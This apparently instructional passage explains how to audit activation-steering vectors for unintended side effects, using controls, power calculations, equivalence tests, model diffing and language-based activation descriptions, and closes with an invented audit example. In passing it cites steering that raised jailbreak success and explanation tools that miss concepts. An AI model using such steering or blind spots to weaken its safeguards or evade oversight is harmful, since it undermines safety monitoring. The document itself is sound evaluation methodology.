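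Developers tend to list the side effects they already expect. To avoid this, a colleague who hasn't seen the vector can draw behaviours at random from a long list. The developer can also use this random sample to estimate how many of the untested behaviours changed. If 14% of the behaviours on the list had changed, the chance that 20 random picks would miss all of them is 0.86²⁰, or about 5%. A developer who finds no change in 20 can therefore be fairly confident that fewer than 14% of the behaviours on the list changed by an amount the tests could detect.

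### The unsteered model and the choice of strength

Running the unsteered model twice shows how much the scores vary without any steering. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes this kind of check as a null test, which compares two samples from the same model. It adapts an earlier method by Kaplan that also used positive controls, changes the researchers know to be real. If an instruction to be brief doesn't change a developer's measure of brevity, that measure won't detect a side effect on brevity either.

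Developers who test a range of steering strengths should include the exact value they plan to use and, for suppression, focus on negative coefficients. They should also choose the strength on one set of prompts and test it on another, because the setting that looks best on the first set does so partly by chance.

Raj's experiment shows how much it matters to check side effects on new questions. For each behaviour, Raj looked for the strength with the largest effect that kept losses on three multiple-choice tests within a limit of 1, 3 or 5 percentage points, then tried the same settings on new questions. The intended effects barely changed, with an average gain in probability of 0.125 at first and 0.124 on the new questions. The limits on lost ability held up less well. With a 3-point limit, 40 of 55 settings still worked and stayed within the limit, but with a 1-point limit, only 9 of 24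 did.

A developer can't enforce a limit smaller than the noise in the test. Some of the failures at the 1-point limit are probably noise, as Raj acknowledges, because a setting passed only if the lower end of its confidence interval stayed within the limit. Suppose steering changes whether the model is right on 5% of 1,500 questions, with as many gains as losses. The lower end of the interval then falls about a point below the estimate, so a vector that did no damage would fail about half the time on that test alone.

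### Random directions and a plain instruction

One random direction isn't enough to control for the size of the push. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a single random direction lowered the measured behaviour by 6.6 percentage points at one strength and 7.8 at double the strength. Another random direction might have had no effect, or raised it. Raj used 20 random directions for each setting.

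Two pushes of equal length can still disturb a model by different amounts, because later layers respond more strongly to some directions. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, therefore matched their random directions by output divergence. They ran the model on neutral prompts with and without steering and calculated the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of next-token probabilities. For each direction, they then searched for the coefficient that gave an average divergence between 0.09 and 0.11. For small pushes,

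divergence ≈ ½c²(vᵀFv)

where *c* is the coefficient, *v* is the direction and the matrix *F* describes how sensitive the output is to each direction. Doubling the coefficient therefore roughly quadruples the divergence.

A third control rebuilds the steering vector after randomly swapping the two sides of some of its example pairs. This should remove the behaviour from the vector and keep everything else about the examples, but some of the behaviour often remains. In Qwen3-14B, Luo and colleagues found that a quarter of the 320 vectors built this way had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with the real one. Four had a larger effect than the real vector, and all four had cosine similarities above 0.8 with it. A developer who uses this control should publish these similarities, because without them a real effect may look no better than chance.

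Raj ran all three kinds of control, and their average effect on the steered behaviour was close to zero. An audit of side effects has to run them on the neighbouring behaviours too. If random directions do the same damage as the chosen vector, the steering is too strong, but if only the chosen vector does it, the developer needs a different one.

Comparing steering with an instruction shows whether steering is worth using at all. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods on two Gemma models, using 15 measures. No activation steering method made the model express the target concept more strongly than a prompt did without also causing larger side effects overall. With prompts in other languages, the intended effect often survived, but the side effects tended to get worse.

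Instructions can also impair a model's other abilities, so they need the same tests as steering. In the smallest of three models in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026), prompting for a concept left accuracy on a short knowledge test at 54% but cut accuracy on a maths test from 79% to 61%. One kind of trained steering vector cut maths accuracy to 11%. These experiments made models express a concept, and the comparison between prompting and steering may differ when the goal is to avoid one.

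### What multiple-choice tests miss

Most evaluations of steering rely on multiple-choice tests because they are easy to run and have an answer key. Li and colleagues found that steering that made jailbreaks more successful usually changed scores on MMLU and a trivia test by less than five points.

Raj's study gives a more direct comparison because every setting had already passed a check on three multiple-choice tests. At the 3-point budget, the steered models lost an average of 10.2 percentage points on GSM8K, which requires written solutions to maths problems. Ordinary text also became 6.6% harder for them to predict. The maths result is reliable only as an average, because Raj used 64 questions per setting and the loss was statistically clear in 14 of the 56 settings.

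The intended effect can fail in written answers as well. Raj had a language model score replies from 0 to 4 for the steered behaviour:

| Behaviour | Steered against | Unsteered | Steered towards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | about 2.08 | 1.86 | about 2.08 |

The hallucination vectors usually worked as intended on a two-choice version of TruthfulQA, but steering against hallucination did not improve written replies and may have made them slightly worse. The difference is small and comes from 24 prompts per model, so it may be noise.

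A multiple-choice score depends on which of a few given answers the model prefers. In a written reply, the model reads its own earlier words, so a small error can grow over hundreds of tokens. Some of Raj's steered replies hadn't ended when they reached the 4,096-token limit. Raj removed 12 of 288 sets of replies for this reason, seven of them because of Llama 3.1 steered against refusal. Removing them is reasonable when comparing scores, but an audit should count replies that don't end as a side effect.

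Written answers need a judge, and the judge may be wrong. Luo and colleagues' judge failed a comparison with three human raters, scoring 0.56 on a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect. Exact matching can be too strict. The post *why attack success rate gives a false picture of backdoor* describes a measure under which a model counts as cured of a fixed reply if it writes "We are sorry" instead of "I am sorry". Using several tests per behaviour, such as a word count, a judge and a person reading a sample of replies, reduces the risk that one bad measure determines the result, because these tests are unlikely to fail in the same way.

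### How many prompts a test needs

Small tests miss most side effects of a realistic size. Suppose an unwanted behaviour appears in a share p₁ of replies without steering and p₂ with it. The number of prompts needed for each condition is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning that it detects a real change of this size four times out of five. For a behaviour that starts at 5%, the formula gives:

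| Rate after steering | Prompts per condition |
|---|---|
| 6% | 8,200 |
| 8% | 1,060 |
| 10% | 430 |
| 15% | 140 |

With 100 prompts per condition, the rate would have to reach about 17% before the test had 80% power.

Using the same prompts with and without steering can reduce the number of prompts needed, because it removes the effect of differences in prompt difficulty. If the rate rises from 5% to 8% because 4% of prompts start to show the behaviour and 1% stop, a paired test needs only about 430 prompts. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a formula for planning such tests. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) checked five general-purpose calculators and found that three give half the required number when people apply a common correction for pairing.

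Sampling several replies to each prompt also helps. In an example from *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025), averaging repeated answers lowered the smallest significant difference in a paired test from 8 percentage points to between 2 and 4. But four replies to one prompt give less information than single replies to four prompts. If replies to the same prompt have a correlation of 0.5, then 1,000 replies to 250 prompts give about as much information as 400 independent replies. *A Calibrated Instrument* handles a similar problem with paraphrases by resampling whole questions to calculate its error bars.

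### False alarms across many behaviours

A developer who steers one of Ong and colleagues' 67 behaviours has 66 others to test. Testing each at the 5% significance level would give about three false alarms on average, even if steering changed none of them. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 97%.

The Holm correction limits the chance of any false alarm to 5%. The developer sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05/66, the next with 0.05/65 and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. The correction can change a conclusion. At one strength in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, the 95% confidence intervals for steering in both directions excluded zero, but the corrected p-values were 0.0549, just above 0.05.

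The stricter threshold also makes the test less sensitive. Detecting a rise from 5% to 8% at a threshold of 0.05/66 takes about 2,400 prompts per condition instead of 1,060. A two-stage plan needs fewer prompts. The developer first screens all 66 behaviours with the more lenient Benjamini–Hochberg correction that Ong and colleagues used, then tests only the flagged ones on new prompts. If the screen flags five, the Holm correction starts at 0.05/5, and each behaviour needs about 1,570 new prompts per condition.

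### Showing that a behaviour stayed the same

A non-significant result doesn't show that nothing changed. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) points out that a test can be too small to detect any difference. Suppose a behaviour appears in 10 of 200 replies without steering and in 14 of 200 with it. The difference is far from significant, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 2.7 percentage points to a rise of 6.7, so the rate could have more than doubled.

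An equivalence test checks whether the data rule out a change large enough to matter. The developer chooses a margin in advance, such as 2 percentage points, and runs two one-sided tests, one for a rise of at least 2 points and one for a fall of at least 2. The behaviour passes if the tests reject both possibilities, which happens when the 90% confidence interval lies entirely within the margin. In the example above, that interval runs from −1.9 to 5.9, so the behaviour fails.

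Passing an equivalence test takes many prompts. If the true rate is 5% in both conditions, a test with a 2-percentage-point margin needs about 2,030 prompts per condition for 80% power. A 1-point margin needs four times as many.

A change can also be real but small enough to pass an equivalence test. *NOLLI* (2026), a set of puzzles in English and Korean, allowed a margin of 10 points between the two languages. Four models had significant differences of up to 4.8 points, but all four counted as equivalent. Whether 10 points is a sensible margin depends on the use, and researchers have to decide this before seeing the data. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) explains that a margin worked out afterwards only shows which changes the data exclude. The same paper warns that changes too small to detect could build up when one model's output repeatedly becomes another's input.

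### Checks inside the model

Output divergence on neutral text measures, as a single number, how much steering has changed the model's predictions. It takes the fewest resources of any internal check and doesn't depend on a list of behaviours. If the number is much higher than expected, the developer should look for the cause before running more demanding tests.

A low average is less reassuring, because it can hide large changes to a few texts. If the divergence is 0 on 99 texts and 5 on the hundredth, the average is only 0.05, half of what Luo and colleagues allowed. Neutral text may also never bring out the behaviour that steering could change. The developer should look at the highest values as well as the average, and repeat the check on customer complaints, harmful requests and other kinds of prompt the model will receive.

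Probes can then suggest which behaviour has changed. A developer trains a linear probe for each behaviour on the unsteered model and compares its readings before and after steering. At the steered layer, the change in a reading follows directly from the angle between the steering vector and the probe, so it gives no information beyond their cosine similarity. Readings from later layers are more useful because they include the effects of steering on the model's subsequent processing. Ong and colleagues found that ordinary probes can give inaccurate readings on steered text, so some of these probes need refitting on it.

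### Comparing the features of two models

When a developer suppresses a behaviour through training, they can compare the model before and after using model diffing, which looks for features that differ between the two versions. A common tool is the crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder trained on the activations of both models at once. It describes each piece of text with one set of feature strengths but learns a separate direction for each feature in each model. If a feature's direction has almost no length in one model, only the other model uses that feature.

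*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) compared models from different companies, such as Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, using 100 million matched pairs of activations. When a feature seemed relevant to a difference in behaviour, the researchers steered with it to test whether it caused that difference. An audit needs this step too, because feature labels are often misleading.

*Reviving Your MNEME* (2025) uses model diffing to look for side effects. The method compares the original and modified models on general text, without using the data from the modification. The researchers tried it on five models after unlearning, harmless fine-tuning and the kind of narrow training that causes emergent misalignment. They report up to 95% accuracy in predicting side effects, and could partly reverse the effects by retraining on the texts that most activated the changed features. That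 accuracy is a best case for side effects that existing benchmarks can confirm, so it doesn't show how often the method would find a change that nobody has a test for.

Narrow training may be the hardest case, because the two versions of the model are nearly identical and a crosscoder can use most of its features on what they share. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) adapts the crosscoder to this case.

A developer can compare activations with and without the steering vector, even though activation steering doesn't produce a second set of weights. They should do this at a layer after the steered one, because at the steered layer the difference is just the vector.

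### Descriptions in words

Newer tools describe activations in ordinary language, which could reveal a side effect without a list of features or behaviours to check. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. According to *Activation Oracles* (2025), it can also take the difference between two activations as input, so a developer could ask it what steering has changed.

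A natural language autoencoder describes an activation without being given a question about it. As *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) explains, it consists of two models. One writes a description of the activation, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards both models when the rebuilt activation closely matches the original.

The reward doesn't require the description to explain the activation well. A description could identify an activation by mentioning the topic and a few unusual words but omit that the model is about to flatter the user. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an early test by Chalnev in which descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. But simple linear probes classified the same activations better. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without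 Explaining* (2026) describes the same limitation in its title.

Oracles also have gaps. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) studies fine-tuned oracles that fail to report particular concepts even when the information is in the activation. A developer can check for such gaps by adding a known change, such as a vector for warmth, and asking the tool what is different. If it misses the added warmth, its failure to report a change in warmth during the real audit is not evidence that warmth is unchanged. When a tool does report a change, the developer should treat the report as a suggestion for a new behavioural test.

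### An illustration with creature metaphors

In this hypothetical audit with invented figures, a company finds that 4% of its model's ordinary replies contain an unnecessary creature metaphor, like OpenAI's goblins. It builds a steering vector from replies with and without such metaphors and plans to subtract it.

The developers list 20 neighbouring behaviours. Some, such as folk tales and advice about animals, are close in meaning to the habit. Others, such as playfulness and other whimsical metaphors, have the largest cosines with the vector. Explanations of software bugs are included because the habit is most common there. A colleague draws ten more at random, including the refusal of disguised harmful requests. For all 20, the developers decide that a change of 3 percentage points would matter.

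They choose a strength on separate prompts, then run 1,000 prompts per behaviour in each condition. The random condition uses 20 directions with 50 prompts each. These are five of the results:

| Measure | Unsteered | Vector subtracted | Random directions | Instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary replies with a creature metaphor | 4.0% | 0.5% | 3.8% | 0.7% |
| Ordinary replies with another whimsical metaphor | 6.0% | 9.0% | 6.2% | 8.8% |
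| Folk tales that keep the creature the user asked for | 96.0% | 88.0% | 95.4% | 95.2% |
| Correct advice about pets and pests | 90.0% | 89.0% | 90.3% | 89.8% |
| Disguised harmful requests refused | 95.0% | 95.2% | 94.7% | 95.1% |

The vector suppresses the unwanted behaviour, but it also makes the model worse at folk tales. This loss is still clearly significant after the Holm correction, and neither the random directions nor the instruction causes it, so the vector probably contains something about creatures in general.

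The rise in other whimsical metaphors has a p-value of about 0.01. That would be significant in a single test but isn't after correcting for 20 tests, so the developers need about 1,200 new prompts per condition to check it. The instruction produced almost the same rise. If the rise is real, the model is probably replacing one kind of metaphor with another, and a more precise vector wouldn't prevent that.

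Neither of the last two measures changed significantly, but only refusals pass the equivalence test. The 90% confidence interval for the change in refusals runs from −1.4 to 1.8 points, which is inside the 3-point margin. The interval for advice about animals runs from −3.3 to 1.3, which extends past the margin, so the developers can't yet say that the advice is as good as before.

On these results, the instruction is the better choice. If the company still prefers steering, it could rebuild the vector from pairs in which both replies mention a creature but only one does so needlessly. The subtraction would then cancel most of what needless and legitimate mentions have in common. The developers would need to audit the new vector with new prompts, because they would have designed it around the failures the old prompts revealed.
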